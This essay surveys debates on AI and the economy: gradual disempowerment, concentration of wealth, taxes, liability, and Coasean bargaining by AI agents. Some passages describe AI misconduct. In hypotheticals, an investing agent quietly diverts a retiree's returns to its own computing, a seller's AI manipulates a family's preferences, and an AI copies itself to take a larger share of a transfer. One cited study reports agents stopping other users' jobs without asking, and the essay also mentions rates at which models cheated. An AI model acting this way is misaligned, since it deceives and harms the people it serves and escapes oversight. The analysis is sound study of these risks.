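- AI systems earn wages, but competition drives the wages down to subsistence, which for an AI system means the cost of the computers it runs on. It has nothing left to save or to spend as it likes.
- AI systems earn more than that. Governments can then tax their income at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

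Imas and colleagues provide some support for the second possibility. In a small example, six human coders each earn about six times what they would have if they did not work, because buyers want more code than six people can write and training a seventh coder takes time. But a firm can copy an AI coder for the price of the computing, so competition removes the premium.

One commenter replied that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, yet some companies earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference. Even small savings could matter. Suppose that AI systems own a thousandth as much as people do and reinvest everything at 15 percent a year, while people consume part of their returns and their wealth grows by 5 percent. The AI systems would own more than people after 76 years. Davidson concedes that wages would probably not fall to subsistence, though he expects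 them to come close. A tax could slow the accumulation, but another objection was that AI systems could disguise their income at least as well as corporations do, by blurring the line between consumption and business costs.

Davidson expects wealth to end up in few hands. He finds the story of gradual disempowerment convincing only where AI systems are misaligned or where a small group of people gains power over everyone else. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. He adds that if the process is gradual, people will have time to notice it and respond.

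Davidson then makes the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines hundreds of companies competing to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down the danger. To keep up, people have to use systems that give them very little value and divert more than 99 percent of what they produce to their own ends. Those who object are a shrinking minority, and rival governments distrust each other too much to agree on a halt. Davidson found this case more persuasive than he had expected, but still thought the scenario unlikely.

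### A few rich owners

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why wealth would concentrate once robots can replace workers. When rich people accumulate capital today, each extra machine earns less, because workers can only use so many tools. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Workers also become more valuable, so the inequality caused by accumulating capital corrects itself. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. Once robots can use the extra tools, this correction stops, and capital's share can rise towards 100 percent.

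*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches the same result but distinguishes AI software from the machines it runs on. Software is easy to copy, so chips and robots become the bottleneck. In the long run their owners receive nearly all income, and the shares going to human thinking and AI software shrink towards zero. This requires AI that can do *every* essential task. If people still have to do some of them, those tasks limit total output, and labour keeps a lasting share of income. Both sides of the argument about disempowerment therefore depend on a strong assumption about what AI will be able to do.

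Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Poorer families who do have wealth often hold it in a house, which can't be used to build robots. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

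Some invented numbers show what this would do to the market. The middle column continues the earlier example, and the last is an outcome like the one that Davidson expects:

| Spending by | Today | AI systems direct most of it | A few people own nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 20 | 40 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 160 | 100 |
| AI systems | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
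| Share directed by everyone else | 80% | 16% | 10% |

In the last column, humans have kept all their economic power and every purchase satisfies a human want, so the tracking claim is literally true. Yet 99 percent of people have less influence than they do in the middle column, where AI systems have taken over most of the economy. Other numbers could reverse that order, but it is not obvious that most people should care which of the two happens. Growiec and colleagues similarly note that inequality among a country's citizens is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains.

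There are still reasons to prefer the last column. A government may find a billionaire easier to tax than an AI system it cannot keep up with, and the billionaire may have a conscience or generous children. But she probably won't spend like the people she replaces. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calibrates a model in which an extra dollar of wealth from AI profits adds only about 1.6 cents to demand for consumer goods. This figure exaggerates the contrast with wages, because a dollar of share value is not equivalent to a dollar of yearly pay. Still, money that stays invested funds whatever earns the best return, which may have little to do with what most people need.

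### AI systems that own things, or spend for others

Kulveit and Davidson disagree mainly about whether the scenario in the middle column could happen. AI systems could direct 800 of the 1,000 only if they owned wealth themselves or spent other people's wealth without serving those people.

For now, the law supports Davidson's position. According to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), it generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own things. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to change this, because an AI left to make as much money as possible without supervision will compete just as well if the money belongs to its owner. This is his best point, because most of the other steps towards disempowerment do follow from competition.

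But AI systems could come to control property for other reasons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses an AI that looks for funding, pays its own server costs and outlives its creator. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. The paper suggests giving such systems a limited legal personhood, much as a court can arrest a ship whose owner is far away. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes AI-run corporations called "A-corps", and accepts that the successful ones would accumulate resources. It argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that a human owner would be unlikely to let an A-corp spend its assets on the AI's private goals. That is reassuring as long as the owner can tell how the assets are used.

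Some spending could stop following living people's wants without anyone breaking the rules. A rich man could leave his fortune to a foundation for mathematics, with AI trustees who reinvest the proceeds and fund more proofs indefinitely. After his death, the trustees would still be doing what he asked, but how they spent the money would no longer depend on what any living person wants.

It is harder to police how an AI agent spends a person's money than who owns it. Suppose an agent invests $500,000 for a retired woman. It could earn her 8 percent a year, but it earns her 5 percent and spends the other $15,000 on computing that does nothing for her. The return seems reasonable to her, so she is satisfied. Official statistics would count her as the owner of the money, but the market would respond to how the agent spends it.

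Kulveit made this point in a comment on Davidson's post, using the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in what taxes were collected and could spend the proceeds. The office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has hardly any say. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it. If that history is right, the comparison suggests an open struggle with AI rather than a gradual, unnoticed loss of human power.

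Davidson would call the retired woman's agent badly misaligned, and he already agrees that misaligned AI is dangerous, so part of the disagreement is about the word "misaligned". Kulveit replies that an AI could do what its developer wants and approves, and resolve conflicts tolerably well, without protecting people in general. A pension fund's AI might faithfully serve the fund's growth more than its pensioners. Davidson asks why the people in charge would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. They might, if the AI told them the truth and they were willing to hear it. Gray Swan's cheating rates are mixed evidence on whether AIs would be honest, since the rates varied so much between models.

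Davidson's owners also need a state that protects their property even when it no longer needs their work. Today, a worker who loses her savings can earn more. If everybody lived on capital, anyone who lost it might go hungry, as a pensioner might now if she lost her pension.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, raises the concern that governments dependent on AI revenue would neglect their citizens, as some oil-dependent governments do. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudis and Omanis don't, but they have little say in how they are governed, so their countries better illustrate relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment. Norwegians have kept their political influence despite their country's oil wealth, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Its example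 is therefore most encouraging for countries that establish democratic institutions before AI revenue arrives.

### When sending people money is not enough

Suppose a government stays loyal to its citizens and shares out the income from AI. The second welfare theorem seems to imply that, once the government has redistributed what people own, markets can reach any efficient outcome without further intervention. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) asks what this would require if some AI systems were too capable for institutions to check or respond to in time.

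The usual proof looks for prices at which nobody can afford anything they like better than their part of the chosen outcome. Perrier's version of an outcome includes rights as well as goods, and proves that the method can work only if seven conditions hold. One is mathematical, and ensures that suitable prices exist. The other six are about the people and AI systems in the economy:

- Institutions have settled whose welfare counts. An outcome that is efficient for ten people may not be efficient for ten people and an AI system.
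- AI systems have stable preferences, or there is a public rule for choosing among them. A system might put privacy first in one setting and extra memory first in another, with no single ranking behind both choices.
- The law directly protects any right that money cannot replace. If no sum would make up for losing control over your own medical treatment, a larger cheque is no substitute for a law.
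- Nobody manipulates people's preferences between the time they receive the money and the time they spend it.
- Rules or prices cover AI systems that rewrite, copy or merge themselves, wherever this would affect the outcome.
- Officials can verify the result, so an AI system cannot merely look as if it is complying.

A government might give a family enough money to rent a house with a garden, which is what they want most. Before they sign the lease, a seller's AI manipulates them into wanting a year of luxury entertainment instead. The transfer was the right size and the family bought what they wanted at the time, but the market did not deliver the outcome the government chose. A neighbour disturbed by a leaf blower still wants quiet, so we can measure the harm against that wish. Manipulation is a harder problem because it changes the wish itself. Perrier does not object when people change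 their minds because they learned something from public information.

An AI system could also take most of an equal transfer by copying itself. Suppose a government decides to count one AI system as a recipient and divides $1,100 equally among it and ten people, so each gets $100. If the AI first makes 89 copies of itself, there are 100 recipients with $11 each, and the AI and its copies get $990 of the total. The government could refuse to count copies, but it would need a reason for counting the original and not the copies.

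The theorem does not show that redistribution would fail. Its conditions are necessary only for the standard method of proof, and Perrier notes that other methods might succeed without them. Existing economies don't fully meet the conditions either, since advertisers change people's wants, and basic incomes could still do a lot of good where the conditions aren't met. But the conditions reveal a gap in Davidson's reply, which relies mostly on people having money. Somebody would also have to decide which rights to protect and who counts, and prices can't settle those questions.

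The outcome in the table's middle column is better or worse depending on whose welfare counts. If the AI systems that direct 800 of the 1,000 feel nothing, four-fifths of the economy benefits nobody. If they have welfare, as some may, part of that spending could do some good, and taking it away might harm them. Prices and quantities would be the same in both cases.

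## Taxes, liability and bargaining as ways to price what markets leave out

Once a society has decided whose welfare counts, it can try to make the price of an activity include the harm it does to them. Suppose a factory would gain $200,000 a year by burning a dirtier fuel, and the smoke would cost each of 10,000 residents $30 a year in coughs, dirty washing and closed windows. Their combined loss of $300,000 is $100,000 more than the factory's gain. The factory will burn the fuel anyway, because the residents' losses do not appear in its accounts.

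A government could tax the smoke, a court could make the factory pay for the damage, or the residents could negotiate a deal with the factory. Each requires somebody to know things that cannot be learned from existing prices.

### A tax equal to the harm

Economists call a tax equal to the harm a *Pigouvian tax*, after Arthur Pigou, who published *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. If burning the dirty fuel costs the factory $300,000 in tax, it will stay with the clean one. If the dirty fuel were worth $400,000 to the factory, it would pay the tax and burn the fuel, and the gain would exceed the harm. The government only has to know the size of the harm, because the factory can work out what the fuel is worth to it.

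A tax on each tonne can also do better than a ban. Suppose the factory would emit ten tonnes of soot, each doing $30,000 of harm, and could avoid six of them for $10,000 each and the other four for $35,000 each. With a tax of $30,000 a tonne, it avoids the six and pays the tax on the other four. A ban would leave society $20,000 worse off than the tax, because avoiding each of the last four tonnes costs $5,000 more than the harm it would prevent.

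The $30,000 figure is hard to establish. If officials ask residents what they would pay for clean air, and the residents can afford only $15 each, the officials will put the total harm at $150,000. The factory will pay that much tax and pollute. A tax based on willingness to pay therefore gives more weight to people with higher incomes, just as the market it is meant to correct does.

A tax suits some of AI's harms, such as the carbon dioxide from a data centre's turbines, because officials can measure the emissions and every tonne does the same damage. They have no comparable way to measure flattery by AI systems. A government might instead tax something easier to measure, such as computing capacity, but in Pinter's model a small charge on AI capacity helped in one industry and did harm in another.

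AI agents read far more web pages than people do, and the sites bear the cost of the traffic. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pay-per-crawl" feature from Cloudflare, a company that helps websites manage traffic, which lets site owners charge agents for access. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues see Pigou's logic in it, since whoever causes the cost pays for it. Unlike with a tax, the site owner sets the charge and keeps the money, so the government doesn't have to estimate the harm.

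### Liability, and damages too large to collect

Setting a tax requires estimating the harm in advance. Under liability, a court makes somebody pay for harm after it happens, which gives companies a reason to prevent it.

The two main liability rules are *negligence*, under which people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, and *strict liability*, under which they pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. A court applying negligence must decide which precautions were reasonable, and there is little established practice to guide it when an AI agent works alone for a week. Strict liability avoids that question, but the court still has to establish who caused the harm, which may be hard if one company trained the model, another adapted it and a customer gave it bad instructions. Shahidi and colleagues report that the choice between the rules remains contested. They regard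 the European Union's 2024 product liability directive as the most advanced attempt so far to deal with the problem. It extends liability to software and updates, so a developer is also responsible for later versions of its product.

Liability works best when one victim suffers a large loss and can show who caused it, as Hugging Face might after OpenAI's agents attacked it. It works worse for the residents, since a $30 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, although they could sue as a group. It works worst when the harm is greater than everything the company owns.

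Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion, and its new system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. If a $200 million safety test would remove the risk, society would gain five times what the test costs, but the company would still expect to save $150 million by skipping it.

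A government could require the company to buy insurance. Insurers charge more for riskier conduct, so the premium works rather like a tax, and insurers lose money if they set it too low. An insurer might insist on the safety test, but it will consider only the losses it covers. If it covers $100 billion, removing the risk saves it $100 million on average, which is still less than the test costs. Covering the full $1 trillion would make the test worthwhile, but insurers seem very unlikely to risk that much on one company.

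Insurers also base prices on past claims. They have data on millions of car crashes, most of them unrelated, but on few serious AI accidents. And if thousands of firms rent the same model, one fault could lead to thousands of claims on the same day.

Courts could instead charge companies for near misses. If an agent caused $10 million of damage in a way that might easily have caused $1 trillion, a judge could add a penalty for the larger risk while the company is still able to pay. The judge would have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen, roughly as a government must when it sets a tax. No trial could follow if AI killed everyone, so only taxes or rules imposed beforehand can help with that risk.

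### Coase and the right to pollute

Under both methods, someone in authority makes the factory pay for the harm it does. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that this leaves out half of the problem. Stopping the smoke protects the residents but harms the factory, so we have to decide which of them to allow to harm the other. Suppose that each resident could avoid all the harm with a $5 air filter. A tax of $300,000 would make the factory give up a fuel worth $200,000 to it, even though $50,000 of filters would have prevented the harm.

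Ronald Coase had already defended this view one evening in Chicago before some twenty economists, including Milton Friedman and George Stigler. Stigler recalled that the vote was twenty to one for Pigou at the start and twenty-one to none for Coase at the end. According to Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, nobody really voted, but Coase agreed that the story gave a fair impression of the evening.

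Stigler later gave the name *Coase theorem* to one part of the argument. Economists have stated it in dozens of ways, some of which contradict each other. Medema's careful version has two parts:

- If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start.
- They will reach the *same* outcome whoever holds the rights only under further conditions, including that a lack of wealth does not limit how much people can bid for what they value.

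If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents could offer it $25 each, or $250,000 in total, to keep using the clean fuel. The factory would be $50,000 better off than if it polluted, and each resident would save $5, so the two sides would split the $100,000 surplus equally. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory would have to offer them at least $300,000 for permission to pollute, which is worth only $200,000 to it. It would therefore use the clean fuel in this case too.

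But somebody has to find the 10,000 residents, learn what the smoke costs them, draw up the agreement and collect the money. If that costs $20 a head, the total is $200,000, twice the surplus, and there will be no deal. At $1 a head, it costs $10,000 and a deal is possible. The residents' wealth matters as well:

| Who holds the right | Cost of bargaining, per resident | Most each resident can afford | What happens |
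|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | $20 | $30 | It pollutes |
| Factory | $1 | $30 | The residents pay it to stop |
| Factory | $1 | $15 | It pollutes |
| Residents | $1 or $20 | $15 or $30 | It does not pollute |

In the third row, the residents dislike the smoke as much as before but can raise only $150,000, so they still breathe it even though bargaining costs almost nothing. The last row assumes they would not accept less than $30 each. If they needed cash badly enough to sell at $15 each, the factory could buy the right to pollute for $150,000.

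When residents can afford only $15, both outcomes are Pareto efficient. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents cannot pay it enough to stop. If the residents have the right to clean air, the factory will not pay them enough to accept the pollution. Efficiency therefore gives no reason to prefer either outcome. Whether people should have to pay for clean air is a moral question, and bargaining cannot settle who holds the right, just as it could not between the mother and the chatbot company.

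Coase would not have been surprised that bargaining fails at $20 per person. Medema explains that Coase used costless bargaining as a fiction, to show that Pigou's taxes were also unnecessary in the frictionless world economists then liked to study. Coase devoted about two-thirds of his article to the costs of coordination in the real world, where markets, firms and governments are ways of settling a conflict that all have costs and should be compared.

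### Krier's bargaining agents

AI could change that comparison. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that knows what they value and bargains for them almost for free. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity.

In Krier's pollution example, your child has asthma, so your agent announces a high price for driving a diesel truck down your street. The truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour, and either pays you and your neighbours or goes another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everybody's agent drops the price to zero. A diesel ban would treat all these journeys alike. Krier also imagines a factory that proposes to increase its emissions, and 10,000 residents whose agents instantly form a coalition and name one price for accepting the increase. In our example,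 such a coalition would move the town from the first row of the table to the second.

Bargaining among many people is also difficult because one person can hold out for a very large payment. Krier proposes a *bargaining club* to address this. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same price, so Krier expects that a homeowner who overstates their minimum will gain nothing and may prevent the deal.

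It is hard to give homeowners a reason to be honest about the least they would accept. Suppose a club is bargaining with a developer over a new building on behalf of three owners. They would accept $1,000, $1,000 and $4,000, and the developer would pay up to $9,000 in all. If everyone must get the same price and nobody may lose, each owner must get at least $4,000, so the club asks for $12,000 and the developer walks away. Paying each owner their own minimum would take only $6,000, but then each has a reason to exaggerate. The club could instead pay everyone $2,000, but the third owner would be worse off than if the building had never gone up. Better software will not remove this choice, because only the owners know their own minimums.

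Krier would also discourage inflated claims by regularly charging people a percentage of the value they declare. At 1 percent a year, someone who tried to block a building by claiming their property was worth $10 million would owe $100,000 annually. But an old woman who truly would not leave her home for less than $2 million would owe $20,000 a year even though her claim was honest, and she might not be able to pay it.

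His other safeguard is that a coalition that vetoes a project must compensate the wider public for the benefits it loses, such as lower rents. That is fair to people who need somewhere to live, but it changes who holds the right. Suppose the factory's $200,000 gain would reach the public as cheaper goods. Residents with a right to clean air could still veto the factory, but they would each owe $20 in compensation. If they can afford only $15 each, they can't use the veto, which leaves them in almost the same position as when the factory held the right.

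Krier acknowledges the problem of unequal wealth, using the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He calls the starting allocation of rights a collective, normative choice, and would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and revise them democratically. He also suggests public funding for basic agents. This would give every resident a capable negotiator, but an agent whose owner has $15 still could not bid more than that.

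For some questions, therefore, Krier would have the agents cast equal votes instead of bidding money, but someone must decide which questions those are. He mentions neighbourhood character as one, yet in his main example of it, the ugly building, the outcome depends on what the developer and the homeowners are willing to pay. Whichever method the town used, a resident who lost could reasonably complain that it should have used the other.

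Krier would leave some risks to the state instead of to bargaining, such as the deliberate release of a deadly pathogen, because someone who wants to do that will not negotiate a fair price. The state would also enforce contracts and forbid agents to commit crimes.

### How AI agents behave when they share things

Shahidi and colleagues agree with Krier that AI agents could make searching, negotiating and checking contracts much cheaper, but they leave open whether people would be better off overall. An agent can read every review and hold hundreds of negotiations at once without tiring. But when applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that choosing becomes harder. Similarly, if complaining takes no effort, agents may demand compensation from the factory for every faint smell, and the factory could struggle to tell which residents are ill. A commenter on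 Krier's essay pointed out that some of the effort we put into transactions is useful because it shows that we are serious.

Whom the agent works for also matters. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent that you bring with you to one that a platform lends you. The borrowed agent may work more smoothly, but it may also steer you towards whatever profits the platform. According to *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), platform companies will control the first successful agents by default and use them to take a larger cut of transactions. Krier expects customers to abandon disloyal agents quickly, since switching should be very easy. That is plausible when customers can see that an agent has served them badly, as when it books a bad hotel. But a resident whose agent pays a factory $29 to keep the air clean can't find out that the factory would have accepted $21, and so wouldn't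 know to switch.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when several people's agents have to share something. In 77 scenarios with up to five leading models, they compared a group of agents that each served one person against a single agent, the *coordinator*, that served everybody.

In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs, and it was too small for all of them. Each agent knew how much its own user's jobs mattered. The table shows how much of the greatest possible value the groups achieved:

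| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger groups did worse. In groups of four, 66 percent of Sonnet 5's agents acted at some point, compared with 10 percent in groups of sixteen. The rest left the budget to the others. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

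In another set, the agents placed a joint order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The requester's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order had seen it only about half to two-thirds of the time. It often finished before reading its messages.

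These failures are evidence against the idea that 10,000 agents will form a coalition instantly. They don't show that Krier's scheme would fail, because the agents had no prices and could not pay each other. A fairer test would give each researcher a share of the budget and let the agents trade. The coordinator also had an advantage that no government has, because everyone sent it honest requests and had no reason to exaggerate.

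Modest changes helped a great deal. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but groups of sixteen did not. In a third set of scenarios, at a fully booked clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for a coordinator without those instructions. A lead agent resembles Krier's bargaining club in that someone speaks for the group, so the evidence favours his institutions more than it favours leaving agents to sort things out themselves.

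Agents that reason alike can also fail by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had to send a job to service A or service B without seeing what the others chose. The two services could complete eight jobs between them. When the agents learned that A had started working, each could sensibly choose A, but if they all did, B went unused. If each had chosen A with 81 percent probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. A price that rose as A filled up could have spread the agents out. This supports Krier, whose truck agents might all take the same detour without such a price.

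### Moral trade and threats

Agents could also bargain over what their owners think is right. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the world is better for the trade, though neither has changed the other's mind.

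Bargaining works even between opponents. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, they can agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to arrange such trades between donors to America's two main parties, but it closed before anyone could trade, apparently because of unsettled legal questions.

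Moral trade gives some weight to those who cannot bid for themselves, since Victoria can bargain for the chickens Paul would otherwise eat. But the chickens still depend on Victoria having something to offer him. Ord adds that a trade can make things worse according to people who are not part of it.

The main practical obstacle Ord sees is trust. Victoria must trust that Paul really has given up meat, which an AI agent could check from his receipts. She must also trust that he would not have given it up anyway, which Ord calls *counterfactual trust*. Receipts can't show what Paul would have done otherwise, and he may not know himself.

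The same gap leaves room for threats. Ord mentions that someone who thinks animals do not matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they saw that the offers were making things worse. That is less reassuring when the other side starts the bargaining. Suppose a factory with the right to pollute would *lose* $10,000 by burning the dirty fuel. If nobody could bargain, it would use the clean fuel and the residents would pay nothing. But because bargaining is possible, its agent threatens to burn the dirty fuel unless each resident pays $25. A resident's agent that considered only the resident's immediate interest would pay, because $25 is less than $30.

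To the residents, this looks just like the honest deal in which the fuel was worth $200,000. The difference is what the factory would have done otherwise, which only the factory knows. Easier bargaining makes both kinds of offer easier to make, and Krier's coalition would be an easy target because it can collect $250,000 in a second. The residents could instruct their agents never to give in to threats, but the agents would need to recognise one. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) worry that future agents negotiating for governments or companies might escalate a small trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks. They suggest that agents should commit themselves to values as well as outcomes, and propose only agreements that they could justify to everyone involved. They acknowledge that how to stop an agent from falsely claiming such principles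 is an open question.

### Paying for benefit

The bargains described so far put a price on harm, but Edelman and colleagues also propose changing what customers pay for. An AI *market intermediary* would bargain with suppliers on behalf of thousands of people and pay each supplier according to how much it had helped them live well by their own values. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members stayed fit, and nothing extra from members who paid every month but never came.

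Suppose a company sells a $10 companion chatbot to lonely teenagers. An intermediary for 10,000 families might pay the company $5 a month for each teenager, plus another $10 if after six months the teenager has the friendships they said they wanted. A chatbot that talked a teenager out of going to parties would bring in $5, while one that encouraged them to go might bring in $15. Parents could hardly negotiate such a contract individually, but the company would want to keep 10,000 families as customers.

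The intermediary would have to know how the girl's life was going, and how it would have gone without the chatbot. A company could earn the bonus by accepting only girls who were about to make friends anyway, or by teaching the girls to give cheerful answers. Edelman and colleagues want a measure of flourishing that resists manipulation, but they say it is still unclear how to build one and who should bear the risk when results take years. As an alternative, they suggest higher taxes on business that works against people, such as addictive products. Officials would then have to judge which products those are, and they could not do so from sales figures.

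Rewarding a good measure can also do harm if the measure is incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's argument that teachers paid for test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative thinking, which is harder to measure. A school may do better to pay them a fixed salary regardless of scores. Similarly, a bonus for friendships might produce a chatbot that pushes a shy girl into socialising she dislikes, and the families might do better to pay a flat $10 to a company whose judgement they trust.

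### What contracts leave out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons nobody can write a contract that covers everything. People cannot foresee every situation, and thinking about unlikely ones takes a lot of effort. A court could never verify some things, and sometimes it is sensible to wait until more is known. AI agents could reduce the effort, but they could not foresee everything either.

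Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply terms that neither side wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from AI safety research in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, her employer could charge her for it, other people would blame her, and she would feel bad.

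They doubt that programming in a rule about vases would solve the problem. If the boxes held medicine for people who were bleeding to death, the worker should break the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to the patients. They conjecture that AI systems will need to be able to consult the norms around them, as people do.

Krier's agents would make millions of small contracts a day, and all of them would have gaps. For example, a truck's agent might pay a family's agent the agreed fee for diesel fumes, then leave the truck outside a bedroom window at three in the morning with its refrigerator running. The contract doesn't mention noise, but a human driver would probably know better than to park there. If the truck has no driver, the family's agent can demand a new fee for the noise, or a court can decide that the contract already included quiet at night. To decide that, the court would have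 to ask what neighbours owe one another.

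## Whether AI developers can put moral judgement before revenue

AI developers can turn down money because they think it would be wrong to earn it. The truck's owner could likewise decide not to park under a bedroom window at three in the morning, without waiting for a court or a bargaining agent to put a price on the noise. According to the inevitability claim, a developer's refusal makes no difference in the end, because somebody else will build whatever a scrupulous company won't.

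### The argument that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already roughly settled which technologies people will develop, in what order and in what way. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

Barnett and colleagues' first evidence is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Isolated societies also arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over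 10,000 years, yet it too had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Nuclear power and human cloning seem to be counterexamples, since people have restricted both. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams supply electricity at a similar cost. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because those have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone much of an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

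They conclude that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and that AI able to do whole jobs is one. A vacuum still needs a cleaner in the room, but a firm with a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. They add that full automation will be good, so we should speed it up.

The essay therefore claims that the technology will come, that nobody can steer its timing or form, and that it will be good. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

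### Arrival, timing and form

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely prevents an invention. If Bell had given up, Elisha Gray would still have invented the telephone. But both men were trying to build one, and nobody was trying to stop them, so their case is weak evidence of what happens when most of the people able to build something agree not to.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, replies to the essay point by point. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although people could have pushed carts, and that Europeans lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. He also calls the argument unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a neglected technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. This is a little unfair about cloning, because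 anyone could have pointed in advance to its slow benefits as a reason for neglecting it. It is a better criticism of the argument's use of history in general, where we already know which technologies people adopted.

Still, the claim about arrival is plausible for AI, because several rich companies and at least two powerful countries are trying to build it. Some of the people who most want to slow AI down accept the claim. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 but thinks people cannot prevent it altogether.

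The claim about timing is much weaker, and Barnett and colleagues partly concede this when they write that barriers can delay the technology. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Their commercial interest does not refute their argument, but the invitation makes sense only if people can change when the technology arrives. Drago thinks that individual researchers can change this considerably, because so few people are able to advance the best AI systems. He mentions one researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta.

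Nuclear weapons also show how much people can still decide after a technology arrives. Nine countries have them, stockpiles are far smaller than at their Cold War peak, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Treaties helped bring this about, and the leaders of 1950 would have had no reason to negotiate them if they had believed that incentives alone would determine the outcome.

Drago's main example of changing the form a technology takes is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels while they were too expensive to compete, and the panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. He hopes developers can do the same for AI that assists people instead of replacing them, such as a model trained on one person's knowledge that works only for that person. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, whereas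 nobody knows whether a cleaner assisted by AI could ever compete with a thousand robots. Drago says he cannot guarantee it.

Even if robots replace the cleaner, the robots' developers have many other decisions to make. Gray Swan found that models on sale at the same time differed greatly in how often they cheated. Their developers faced similar economic incentives, so those incentives did not determine how honest the models were.

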